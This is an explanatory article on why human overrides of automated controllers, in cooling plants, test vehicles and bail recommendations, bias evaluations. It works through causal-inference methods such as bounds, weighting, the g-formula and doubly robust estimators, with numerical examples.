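# How human overrides confound the evaluation of automated control systems

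## What an override is, and what an evaluation can measure

An override occurs when a person replaces or changes the output of an automated controller while it is running. A building engineer overrides the cooling controls by starting a second chiller by hand when the offices are getting warm. A driver overrides self-driving software by taking the wheel. Designers allow overrides because no controller can handle every situation, but overrides make it hard to tell how good the controller is. After an override, the outcome depends on both the person and the controller, and nobody observes the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened without the override. If a test car finishes the day without a crash, the reason may be its software or a driver who twice steered it away from a cyclist.

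### A cooling plant and a test vehicle

Many automated controllers work by feedback. They measure a quantity, compare it with a target value called the setpoint, and act to reduce the difference. *NeurOpt* (2020), a paper on building climate control, describes a simple case in which a relay switches a room's heating unit on in winter when the temperature falls slightly below the setpoint, and off when it rises slightly above. The setpoint is chosen separately, traditionally by fixed rules, though a supervisory controller can instead adjust it as the weather and the room temperatures change.

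The cooling plant of a large building has the same two layers, with more machines. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a plant works. Circulating chilled water absorbs heat from the warm indoor air, a chiller removes that heat from the water, and cooling towers outside release it by evaporation. Each chiller has its own setpoint for the temperature of the water it produces. A rule-based program above the machines decides which of them run and what their setpoints are. Luo and colleagues tested a program that learned this job from operating data, and the building management system could switch between the learned program and the rules. A human operator oversees the whole plant, watches the readings, hears the complaints and can change settings.

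In a test vehicle, the automated driving system steers, brakes and watches the road while a safety driver sits behind the wheel. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the safety driver responsible for monitoring the surroundings, the vehicle and the driving system, and for taking over immediately when necessary. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, which Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define as one in which the human sets the goals, monitors the system and otherwise does not intervene. The plant operator is also a supervisor in this sense, but the effects of a changed building setting may take minutes or hours to appear, while a safety driver may have a second or two to respond.

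The layers matter because an evaluator has to specify which controller is being evaluated. According to Google's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, operators at the company's data centres can leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules then take over. Data from the hours after such an exit therefore reflect a different automated controller rather than manual control. Software can also alter a controller's output. In the plants that Luo and colleagues studied, the building management system checked each instruction for safety and could modify it before it reached the equipment. Because no person makes that change, it is not an override, and the check is best treated as part of the automation being evaluated.

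### Forms of intervention

In a full takeover, the person does the whole task without the controller. A safety driver does this in an emergency, as does a building operator who switches off the automation and runs the plant manually.

Many interventions are narrower. The control design in *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator* (2017), for an industrial cryogenic plant, lets operators intervene at two levels. An operator may fix one setpoint, and the optimising software then computes the best values for the others given that one. Or the operator may take direct control of a single actuator, and the design then treats the operator as an additional subsystem acting on the plant. After a setpoint change, the automation is still running and a log may well list it as active, but it is working to a setpoint that a person chose. An evaluator who looks only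 at whether the controller was on will attribute the results of that choice to the controller.

A veto stops one proposed action and leaves the controller in place for the next. Google's first cooling system worked this way. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) describes how the system made recommendations and data-centre managers decided whether to carry out each one, until the company handed control to the algorithm. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that building owners who face restrictions on automated control may have people implement the recommendations. Only a rejected recommendation is an override, but an advisory system never operates unassisted, because a person reviews every action first.

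California's rules distinguish two kinds of remote operator. A remote driver steers or brakes in real time, which is a takeover at a distance. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information, advice or a revised goal when it meets a situation it cannot manage. This is closer to a setpoint change, since the automation goes on driving, but a car that finishes its trip after such advice has still had human help.

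Sometimes the system starts the handover. A vehicle may detect a fault, or reach the limit of the conditions it can handle, and request that a person take over. Some vehicles can instead bring themselves to a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, which the California rules call a minimal risk condition. The word disengagement covers the end of automated driving during a trip whether the person starts it (an active disengagement) or the system does (a passive one). A passive disengagement is part of the controller's behaviour and shows a limit that the software detected, while an active one reflects a person's judgement, which may be wrong.

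### Reasons for overriding

People first think of overrides as a way to prevent harm, but this reason is hard to separate from caution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new rules, distinguishes takeovers that respond to a malfunction or degradation of the driving system from "precautionary or routine interventions". The old disengagement reports counted both. A good safety driver takes over before the danger is certain, so a careful test programme will contain many overrides that turn out to have been unnecessary.

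Building operators often override controls because occupants are uncomfortable. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Building operators need support* cites a building commissioner who often finds that operators have switched off the automation and run the heating and cooling by hand to fend off angry occupants. Toronto's auditor found the same practice in city recreation facilities. Operators also override controls for convenience. For *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems*, Balaji, Weibel and Agarwal (2016) interviewed American building operators, who commonly override settings during a repair and then forget to release them. One energy consultant told them that an override like this "just stays for weeks or years". By then, an override made for a sensible reason has become an error. Buildings' *Are Your HVAC Controls Helping or Hurting?* gives the similar example of a manager who changes a temperature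 range after a complaint and never restores it, wasting cooling energy from then on.

People also intervene to get a stuck system moving. A driverless car that has stopped in a junction may need someone to drive it away, and the California rules class this as a manual intervention. The car may have stopped for a reason unrelated to danger, though blocking the road can be dangerous.

An override is necessary if harm would have occurred without it. Neither the reason for an override nor its result settles whether it was necessary. A frightened driver may brake for a hazard that the car was already slowing for, and a driver who takes over out of boredom may happen to avoid a collision. Often the reason isn't recorded either. The building systems that Balaji and colleagues examined kept a limited number of past operator actions and offered no way to attach a note to an override, so an analyst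 who finds one months later may be unable to tell whether it came from a repair, a complaint or a lapse of memory.

### Three quantities, and the decisions that need them

Evaluators may want to know the automation-alone performance, meaning the outcomes the controller would produce if nobody ever overrode it. They may want the joint performance, meaning the outcomes the controller and the person produce together, overrides included. Or they may want to know what the person adds or subtracts, which is the difference between the two. These are easy to confuse because people use "the system" for both the software and the whole arrangement. Douer and Meyer use "system" only for the whole, and name the human and the automated module separately.

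Joint performance is the easiest to observe because it is what happened, but it does not reveal the other two. A poor controller under an alert supervisor and an excellent controller under an idle one can produce the same results. If the controller sometimes requests a handover, automation-alone performance is not well defined until the evaluator specifies what happens when nobody responds. A car that can stop itself safely would stop, but without that ability, the automation-alone case may describe a car that nobody would put on the road.

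A person's override can make the result worse, and whether it does can depend on which outcome the evaluator picks. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) models a community centre where the heating schedule lowers the temperature while elderly visitors are still in the building. When staff override the schedule in the model, the visitors' discomfort disappears and energy use rises slightly. Analysing the data cannot determine whether comfort or energy use should count for more.

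A large role also does not guarantee a large contribution. Douer and Meyer built a mathematical model of how much a human causes the outcomes of a partly automated process, and found that the human share was often low even when the design gave the human major functions. The model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of both the person and the machine, and it ignores time, so it cannot estimate the human share for any particular plant or vehicle. It is still a good reason not to treat a supervisor's presence as proof that the supervisor affects the outcome.

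Which quantity matters depends on the decision. To decide whether to remove the supervisor, evaluators need to know how the automation performs alone. Truck makers face this decision under California's new rules, which require them to start testing with a safety driver and may later let them progress to driverless operation, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. A clean record with a driver aboard reflects the joint performance of the driver and the automation, so it does not establish how the automation would perform without the driver.

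An owner who plans to keep the supervisor should care about the joint performance of the controls and the staff as they actually behave. In the Toronto arenas, the energy retrofits saved less than promised, and the auditor identified manual operation as one of the main problems. The controls might have met the projection if left running. That possibility made no difference to the city's energy bill, but it would matter a good deal to anyone deciding whether to replace the controls or help the operators.

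Training the supervisor requires knowing in which situations overrides prevented harm, in which they caused it, and in which the supervisor should have intervened but did not. Missed overrides are hard to identify because a log of interventions does not record them. Deciding whether a supervisor is worth the salary requires knowing the supervisor's total contribution across all situations.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the variable supervisor

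Operators are not fixed components with known ratings, which complicates all of this. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied process plants, gave the classic account of why in *Ironies of Automation*. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable, and so automates as much as possible, still leaves them every task the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators must then monitor the system and take over in abnormal conditions, which are the hardest cases. Strauch's later tribute to the paper, which borrows its title, places the argument in the aftermath of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, when managers and regulators were calling for the removal of operators to eliminate human error.

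Bainbridge argues that automation also makes people worse at the tasks it leaves them. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who once moved a process smoothly to a new level may now make it oscillate around the target. Operators in manual control keep track of the plant's current state, but this understanding takes time to build, and someone who must act suddenly has to do without it. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. Meanwhile, the feedback controller may be compensating for a growing fault, which keeps the readings normal until the fault is too large for it to correct, and an out-of-practice operator has to take over late.

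The paper argues from other people's experiments and knowledge of industrial plants, and does not measure how much worse overrides become. Later work has mostly treated the problem as real. Strauch points to an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored the automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the operator, treating human variability as an asset on which the usual remedies depend. For an evaluation, though, an operator who improvises well is as hard to hold constant as one whose skills have declined.

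The first consequence for an evaluator is that the supervisor changes as the controller does. Better software needs fewer interventions, so supervisors get less practice, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training. An estimate of what supervisors add to one version of the software may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the supervisors are the same people. Supervisors in a trial may also differ from those in ordinary use, and a trained, paid safety driver is a poor stand-in for an ordinary owner. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, warns against underestimating the demands on users who have to supervise automated vehicles.

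Operators also behave differently as circumstances change. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present. She cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She also quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, and stepped in far more often when loads were heavy. If supervisors generally behave like that, the stretches without overrides in a log will mostly be the easy ones.

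## Why records with overrides mislead

The notation statisticians use to study causes shows which piece of information is missing from a record with overrides and how wrong an estimate can be without it.

### The outcome nobody observes

Suppose a fleet of test cars logs 10,000 risky situations, meaning moments when a collision was possible. In each one, the safety driver either overrides the automation (D = 1) or leaves it in control (D = 0), and the situation either ends in harm (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0). In potential-outcome notation, every situation has two possible results: Y(0) if the automation stays in control and Y(1) if the driver overrides it. The log contains only the result that happened, which is Y(0) when D = 0 and Y(1) when D = 1. When D = 1, Y(0) is the counterfactual outcome.

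An evaluator who wants to judge the automation by itself has to estimate P(Y(0) = 1), the share of all 10,000 situations that would end in harm if nobody ever overrode. This is the estimand, the exact quantity that the evaluation sets out to estimate. Every situation either has an override or doesn't, so the share splits into two parts. Reading the vertical bar as "among situations where":

P(Y(0) = 1) = P(D = 0) × P(Y(0) = 1 | D = 0) + P(D = 1) × P(Y(0) = 1 | D = 1)

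Harm under automation alone equals the share of situations without an override times the harm rate in those situations, plus the share with an override times the harm rate the automation would have had in them. An analyst can calculate all of these from the log except the last rate, P(Y(0) = 1 | D = 1), which we call q. Nobody can observe q because a human overrode the automation in all of those situations.

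Researchers who study courts and banks call this the selective labels problem. A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if the applicant gets the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant misses the hearing only if a judge releases the defendant (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*). *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a program that learns from such records mistakenly estimates how often the outcome occurs among the people a human selected instead of among everyone.

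Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied a case that closely resembles an override. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to require cash bail from an arrested person, and an algorithm can recommend for or against it. The researchers gave the judge the recommendation in randomly chosen hearings, which let them estimate how much the recommendations changed the judge's error rate. They found no significant improvement. The algorithm never decided a case by itself, so they could calculate only a range for its own error rate. When the algorithm favoured bail and the judge released the person anyway, the person's later conduct showed whether the algorithm had been too harsh. But when the algorithm favoured release and the judge required bail, nobody learned what the person would have done if released without it. That happened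 in 89 of the 943 hearings in which the judge did not see the recommendation. Because there were so few of these cases, the researchers could still conclude that the algorithm alone made significantly more errors than the judge on two of the three outcomes studied, failure to appear and new violent crime.

### A worked example

In the fleet's log, drivers overrode the automation in 2,000 of the 10,000 situations. There were 76 harms in the 8,000 situations they left to the automation and 10 harms in the 2,000 they took over. Dividing 76 by 8,000 gives a naive automation rate of 0.95%. Dividing all 86 harms by 10,000 gives a joint rate of 0.86%. Neither is the automation-alone rate, which the decomposition gives as

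0.8 × 0.95% + 0.2 × q = 0.76% + 0.2 × q.

The automation-alone rate is 0.76% if the automation would have handled every overridden situation safely (q is zero) and 20.76% if it would have caused harm in all of them (q is 100%). Worst-case bounds of this type, which Rambachan and colleagues credit to the economist Charles Manski, need no assumption about why people intervened.

| Harms the automation would have caused in the 2,000 overridden situations | Automation-alone harm rate | Net effect of the overrides |
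|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76% | 10 harms added |
| 10 | 0.86% | none |
| 19 | 0.95% | 9 harms prevented |
| 100 | 1.76% | 90 harms prevented |
| 2,000 | 20.76% | 1,990 harms prevented |

Every row fits the log, so we cannot even tell from the log whether the drivers made the fleet safer. The naive rate is correct only if the overridden situations were exactly as dangerous for the automation as the rest, which would mean 19 harms.

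The range is 20 percentage points wide because drivers overrode the system in 20% of the situations. A log ten times as long would leave the range just as wide if drivers overrode the system at the same rate. Fewer overrides would narrow it, but asking drivers to intervene less exposes other people to the danger that the drivers are there to prevent.

Otherwise the range narrows only with an assumption or with information from outside the log. Nobody familiar with the fleet would believe that all 2,000 overrides were necessary, and Rambachan and colleagues show how to include such a judgement in the calculation. An analyst can assume that the overridden situations were between one and five times as dangerous for the automation as the others, which puts the automation-alone rate between 0.95% and 1.71%. Nothing in the log confirms the limit of five, so it is useful to calculate how large the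 ratio must be before a conclusion fails. If the company needs a rate below 1.5%, the overridden situations must have been less than about 3.9 times as dangerous as the rest. Engineers can at least debate whether that is plausible.

A substitute outcome can also help if it can be observed whether or not anyone intervenes. Lenders, for example, look at whether a rejected applicant defaulted on some other loan. For a test car, the substitute might be whether an independent collision alarm sounds before the driver acts. The analyst has to assume that the alarm is as accurate in overridden situations as in others, which is doubtful if drivers often react to things the alarm misses.

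Differences between supervisors are more useful if situations are assigned to them at random. Suppose patient drivers faced a random half of the situations, overrode 10% of them and saw 50 harms in the remaining 4,500. Cautious drivers faced the other half, overrode 30% and saw 26 harms in the remaining 3,500. The harm rate for the automation alone is between 1.00% and 11.00% based on the patient drivers' log, and between 0.52% and 30.52% based on the cautious drivers' log. Both groups used the same software on the same mix of situations, so apart from sampling error, the true rate must lie in both ranges. It is therefore between 1.00% and 11.00%, which excludes the naive figure of 0.95%.

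When failure does little harm, researchers can observe q directly by letting the automation run without overrides. *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026), a paper on robots that can call on a second, slower system for help, includes 5,000 attempts at 50 simulated tasks with that help switched off. The robot failed in 3,008 attempts. Because the researchers knew how each attempt ended without help, they could count the takeovers that would have been needless and the failures that the takeover rule would have missed. A developer cannot run this test in traffic without already trusting the car to drive alone, so some developers replay overridden situations in software instead.

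### How different overrides distort the figures

A timely override prevents a harm that the automation was about to cause, so Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. The naive rate covers only situations without overrides, so it excludes this one and makes the automation look safer than it is. If the automation would have caused 100 harms in the overridden situations, its true rate is 1.76%, nearly twice the naive rate.

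Needless overrides, where no harm would have followed either way, increase the count of interventions without any failure by the automation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists distrust of the software and discomfort among the reasons for manual disengagements in California's test reports. Needless overrides may be very common. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel et al., 2020) reports that more than 99.9% of disengagements by the company's test drivers led to no contact in its simulations, although that count includes every exit from automated driving, and most of those had nothing to do with safety. Needless overrides also raise the naive harm rate, because they remove safe situations from the automation's total. If all 2,000 overrides were needless, the automation's true harm rate would be 0.76%, lower than the naive rate of 0.95%. A real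 log contains both timely and needless overrides, and the errors they cause may or may not partly cancel.

The number of overrides is also a poor measure of safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that the count includes needless interventions and omits dangers that neither the car nor the driver detected and that ended well by luck. They add that a company judged by its disengagement rate has a reason to reduce disengagements rather than danger.

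A harmful override causes harm that the automation would have avoided. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a collision in Mountain View, California, in which a test driver saw a car on the left move abruptly towards his lane, took control and steered into the lane on the right. He had not seen a motorcyclist moving up to pass there, and the collision injured the rider. According to the accident report, quoted in Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*, he took control "out of an abundance of caution". Waymo's simulation indicated that the software would have slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. Waymo was judging its own product, and nobody can check the prediction against what would have happened. If the prediction is correct, judging the software by a tally of crashes involving self-driving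 test cars means blaming it for a crash that a person caused.

Leaving out every crash that follows an override makes the automation look safer than it is, because some drivers take over only after the automation has made a collision unavoidable. The 10 harms in the fleet's log that followed overrides could have involved any mixture of late overrides and harmful ones. An analyst has to investigate each case to know which it was.

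If a supervisor prevents every harm and causes none, the harm record is useless for judging the software. Suppose that in 10,000 situations without supervision, one driving program would cause 10 harms and another would cause 1,000. With such a supervisor at the wheel, neither program's record contains any harms, so the naive rate and the joint rate are zero for both. The number of overrides would distinguish the programs if the supervisor intervened only when necessary. But if the supervisor overrides each program in 2,000 situations, including all the dangerous ones, the two records contain the same totals.

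### Confounding by indication, informative censoring and positivity

Doctors prescribe drugs to people who are ill, so people taking a drug often do worse than people not taking it, even when the drug helps. This is called confounding by indication, which *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, describes as a patient's condition influencing both the chance of treatment and the outcome. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* gives an example from a preliminary analysis in Finland, in which men who took diuretics died of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of men who did not. The association was strongest in men who had taken low doses for a year or less, which one would not expect if the drugs were causing the deaths.

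When a driver overrides an automated controller, the override is the treatment and the approaching danger is the indication for it. In the fleet's log, harm followed 0.5% of overrides and 0.95% of the situations left to the automation, so overriding seems to halve the risk. If drivers took over in the more dangerous situations, the real benefit was larger. If there had been 40 harms after overrides, overriding would have seemed to double the risk, even if the automation would have caused 100 harms in the same situations.

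There is some direct evidence that drivers select situations in this way. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers from 364 drivers using systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before. Takeovers were more likely when the assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than it would have been under the model. This shows that the approaches drivers overrode differed from those they left alone, though it does not prove that the systems would have crashed.

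Analysts can correct for the reasons for overrides that they have on record. Suppose the fleet's log includes the weather. In dry weather there were 8,000 situations, and drivers overrode 800 of them. The automation caused 36 harms in the other 7,200, a rate of 0.5%. In rain there were 2,000 situations, and drivers overrode 1,200. The automation caused 40 harms in the other 800, a rate of 5%. These are the same 2,000 overrides and 76 harms as before. Applying each rate to all the situations in that weather gives 40 harms in dry weather and 100 in rain, so the automation-alone rate is 1.4%. The naive rate was too low because it left out most of the situations in rain.

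The corrected figure assumes that, within each kind of weather, the drivers' decisions to take over were unrelated to how the automation would have performed. If they took over in the worst of the rain, 1.4% is still too low. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug research, notes that epidemiologists have called confounding by indication "intractable", and that its size is hard to assess because it depends on what an individual professional expects. A safety driver may react to a cyclist's glance over the shoulder, which the log doesn't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same difficulty for judges who know more than the court's data contain. It gives a single estimate only by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether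 the judge's decision hides an outcome is unrelated to what that outcome would be.

The same selection affects measurements of how long a controller runs before it fails. An override ends the observation early, which statisticians call censoring. Censoring doesn't bias the estimate when the reason for it is unrelated to performance. If all 2,000 overrides had come from shift changes, the automation would probably have caused about 19 harms in those situations, and the naive rate would be right. But safety drivers stop the run when they expect trouble, so the runs closest to failure enter the log as runs without a failure. An analyst who treats them as ordinary incomplete runs will overestimate how long the controller lasts. This is called informative censoring because the reasons for ending the observation are related to how the automation would have performed next.

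The weather correction also relied on the 800 rainy situations that drivers left to the automation. If drivers had taken over every time it rained, the log would contain no data on the automation's harm rate in rain. This would violate positivity, the condition that the automation is sometimes in control in every kind of situation. Weighting methods make each unassisted situation count for similar ones that drivers overrode, so they would fail without any unassisted rainy situations. Because rain makes up 20% of the situations, the automation-alone rate would again have a range 20 points wide, however well the analyst knew the dry-weather rate. A test programme can create such a gap by design, for example with a rule that drivers must always take over near schools.

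Analysts can check positivity for the features they record, but recording more features can make positivity fail. Adding the time of day, the type of road and the presence of cyclists makes it more plausible that the recorded features account for the drivers' choices. It also divides the data into smaller groups, and in some of them drivers may have overridden the system every time.

### After the supervisor hands back control

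The calculations so far treat each situation as separate. This is reasonable for bail hearings, especially because Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, so that one person's earlier case could not affect a later one. But a car or a cooling plant runs continuously. Let S(t) be its state at time t, such as the position and speed of a car or the temperatures in a building. The next state, S(t+1), depends on S(t) and on the action at time t. An override replaces that action and so changes the next state, which changes what the controller measures and does afterwards.

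If an operator starts a second chiller at two o'clock and restores automatic control at three, the controller takes over a building that is cooler than it would otherwise have been. The log lists the rest of the afternoon as automatic operation, but the comfortable temperatures are partly due to the operator. If the operator overcooled the building, the controller may also use less energy for a few hours than it would have needed by itself. Similarly, when a safety driver changes lanes to pass a lorry and then restores automatic control, the car starts in a lane and at a distance from the next vehicle that the driver chose.

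Potential outcomes must therefore be defined for the whole sequence of overrides. If a driver has ten chances to intervene, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and automation-alone performance is the outcome under the one with no overrides. Strictly, nothing after the first override in a trip belongs to that sequence. The effect of an override often fades. A building may lose the extra cooling overnight, and ten minutes after a takeover a car may be in traffic that the takeover didn't affect. But an analyst who discards the period after each override has to guess how long the effect lasts, and loses the data that follow the hardest moments.

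Carry-over also weakens the bounds. The lower limit of 0.76% rests on the assumption that the 76 harms without an override would also have occurred under automation alone. Some of them may have happened because a driver had handed back control with the vehicle in a bad position, and some situations may have ended safely because of an earlier override. Without overrides, the fleet might not even have met the same 10,000 situations.

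The automation's driving and the driver's overlap around a takeover. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system disengaged, so the log lists part of the driver's response as automated driving. Approaches that began under automation also continued after the driver took over. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the time until contact at the current closing speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. An as-run analysis, which counts only the periods when the controller was in control, would leave the most dangerous moment of these approaches out of the automation's record.

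### Whether joint performance is enough

As long as the driver stays, a fleet manager can fairly set these problems aside, because the public is exposed to the car and the driver together and the log records their joint rate. That rate, 0.86%, is a reasonable forecast for next year if the software, the drivers and the roads stay the same.

The answer no longer holds if the company removes the driver. We can then get only a range from the log, 0.76% to 20.76%, and with carry-over even that range is uncertain. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Waymo's data from cars with a trained operator.

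Giving one person more vehicles to watch has a smaller effect of the same kind. Suppose the automation would have caused 100 harms in the 2,000 overridden situations, and a driver who becomes a remote operator for several cars now catches only half of those situations, at random. The expected total is then 131 harms, made up of the same 76 as before in situations without overrides, 50 in the situations the operator misses, and 5 after the remaining overrides. The joint rate rises from 0.86% to 1.31% with no change in the software. If the automation would have caused only 10 harms in the overridden situations, the joint rate would stay at 0.86%, and the existing records are equally compatible with either case.

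Bainbridge's warning that better automation can weaken its supervisors applies here too. Zhao and colleagues expect safety drivers with better software to be less aware of the traffic and slower to believe that the car needs help, though they did not measure the effect. If the automation would have caused 176 harms by itself and the drivers' overrides reduced that to 86, an update that halves the automation's harms to 88 could still leave the fleet worse off. If the drivers came to trust the update so completely that they stopped intervening, the fleet would have 88 harms, two more than before.

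## Statistical corrections, and experiments that randomise the override

The weather correction raised the fleet's estimated automation-alone harm rate from 0.95% to 1.4%. It belongs to a family of methods that statisticians and epidemiologists developed for incomplete records, such as those of patients who stop treatment because their health changes. Each method uses the situations that supervisors left to the automation to estimate what would have happened in the ones they took over. This works only if the log contains the reasons for the overrides. If it doesn't, evaluators can compare supervisors who intervene at different rates, or run an experiment that randomises whether an override takes effect.

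### Stratification and inverse-probability weighting

The weather correction, which statisticians call stratification, combines separate harm rates for groups of similar situations. Here the groups were dry weather, where drivers overrode 10% of 8,000 situations, and rain, where they overrode 60% of 2,000.

Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same result by a different calculation. The analyst counts only the situations without an override, and multiplies each by one divided by the probability that drivers would leave such a situation to the automation. In dry weather that probability was 90%, so each situation counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11. In rain it was 40%, so each counts as 2.5, representing itself and one and a half rainy situations that drivers took over. The 36 harms in dry weather and the 40 in rain become

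36/0.9 + 40/0.4 = 40 + 100 = 140 harms in 10,000 situations, or 1.4%.

With two groups, weighting is equivalent to stratification. It becomes useful when the log records many features, because dividing the data by all of them would leave most groups nearly empty. The analyst can instead fit a model that predicts the chance of an override from speed, distance, rain and so on, and calculate the weights from its predictions.

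The model must include the features that supervisors react to. *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from human corrections, reports an experiment in which eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. An analyst could calculate progress from a log and include it. But a model that predicts when people intervene doesn't predict when they should. Because the tasks were simulated, the researchers could score each action against a reference, and the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

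Weights become unstable when supervisors nearly always intervene. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 situations had occurred in snow and drivers had taken over in 495 of those. Each of the remaining five would count as 100, so a single harm among them would add one percentage point to the fleet's rate. For its single estimates, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* assumes strict overlap, a stronger form of positivity in which the chance of observing an outcome never falls below a fixed level above zero. Analysts often cap large weights instead, which makes the estimate more stable but reintroduces some of the bias.

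### Trips that an override cuts short

A driver can intervene at many points in a trip, and the first override ends the period in which the automation drove unaided. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights extend the method to this case. Suppose a car passes three junctions and, given everything recorded up to each one, drivers leave the automation in control 90% of the time at the first, 80% at the second and 50% at the third. The chance of passing all three without an override is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, so a car that does so counts as about 2.8 cars. A harm at the second junction counts as 1/0.72, or about 1.4, because the driver's later decision at the third doesn't affect whether the log contains it.

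The epidemiologist James Robins and the statistician Andrea Rotnitzky set out weights of this kind in 1992, and Robins and Dianne Finkelstein later applied them to an AIDS trial in which some patients left their assigned treatment. For a vehicle, the weights let an analyst estimate how long the automation would run before causing harm if nobody stopped it. The estimate for long trips depends on the few that are completed without an override. If drivers leave the automation in control at 90% of junctions, only about one trip in 194 gets through 50 junctions without one.

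Some overrides need less correction than others. Wang and Zhou had reviewers watch recordings of takeovers and keep 6,206 in which the car was staying in its lane or following traffic. They excluded takeovers in which the driver then made a planned turn or lane change, or stopped at a light that the system couldn't handle. A takeover for a planned turn usually has little to do with how well the system was driving, so an analyst could treat it as ordinary censoring once the model includes the route and the type of road.

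### Repeated overrides and the g-formula

Supervisors often hand back control and intervene again, and each override changes the conditions that prompt the next. An operator who starts an extra chiller at one o'clock makes the building cooler at two, and is then less likely to intervene again. The temperature at two is therefore affected by the first override and also affects whether there is a second. An ordinary regression that adjusts for this temperature removes part of the first override's effect, while one that leaves it out mixes the effect of the second override with that of a hot afternoon.

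Robins published a solution, the g-formula, in 1986. He was concerned with workers exposed to hazards over many years, where people who fell ill tended to leave the job and so ended their own exposure. For two decisions, the formula is

P(Y(0,0) = 1) = Σ P(S = s | D₁ = 0) × P(Y = 1 | D₁ = 0, S = s, D₂ = 0),

where D₁ and D₂ show whether the operator overrode the controls in the first and second hours, S is the state of the building between them, and the sum runs over every possible state s. Y(0,0) is the outcome with no override in either hour.

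Suppose a staffing rota unrelated to the weather led operators to override the controls in the first hour on 500 of 1,000 afternoons. At the end of that hour, the building was warm on 200 of the 500 afternoons with automatic control and 50 of the 500 with manual cooling. In the second hour, operators overrode the controls on 80% of the warm afternoons and none of the cool ones. When they left the controls alone, occupants complained on 20% of warm afternoons and 2% of cool ones.

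The log then contains 800 afternoons with automatic control in the second hour, 50 of them warm and 750 cool, and 25 of the 800 brought complaints. That is a rate of 3.1%. To apply the g-formula, the analyst starts from the 40% chance that the building is warm after an hour of automatic control:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%.

The logged rate is about a third of the true rate because manual cooling had made many of the afternoons easy for the controller, and operators had taken over on most of the difficult ones.

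To estimate how a whole day would have gone without overrides, the analyst fits a model of how the building changes from hour to hour under automatic control and runs it forward many times. Errors in the model can accumulate from one hour to the next. The model may also have to predict what happens in conditions that the log doesn't contain. If operators have always stepped in before the offices reached 27 degrees, the log has no data on what the controller does above that temperature, even though the offices might spend much of a hot day there without overrides.

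### Doubly robust estimators and off-policy evaluation

Weighting depends on a model of the supervisor, and the g-formula on a model of the automation and its surroundings. A doubly robust estimator combines the two, and in a large enough log it gives the right answer if either model is correct. For a single decision, let m(X) be the predicted harm rate of the automation in a situation with recorded features X, and e(X) the probability that drivers leave such a situation to the automation. The estimate is the average, over all situations, of

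m(X) + (1 − D) × (Y − m(X)) / e(X).

The second term is zero for situations with an override. For the rest, it corrects the model's prediction by the weighted difference between the actual and predicted outcomes.

Suppose the analyst's harm model is right for dry weather but predicts a 2% harm rate in rain, where the observed rate is 5%. It predicts 40 harms in dry weather and 40 in rain. In the 800 rainy situations left to the automation, it predicts 16 harms, but 40 occurred. Multiplying the excess of 24 by the weight of 2.5 adds 60 harms to the predicted 80 and restores the total of 140. If the harm model is right and the weights are wrong, the predictions match the observed harms on average, so the correction averages zero despite the wrong weights. Robins, Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao introduced estimators of this form in 1994.

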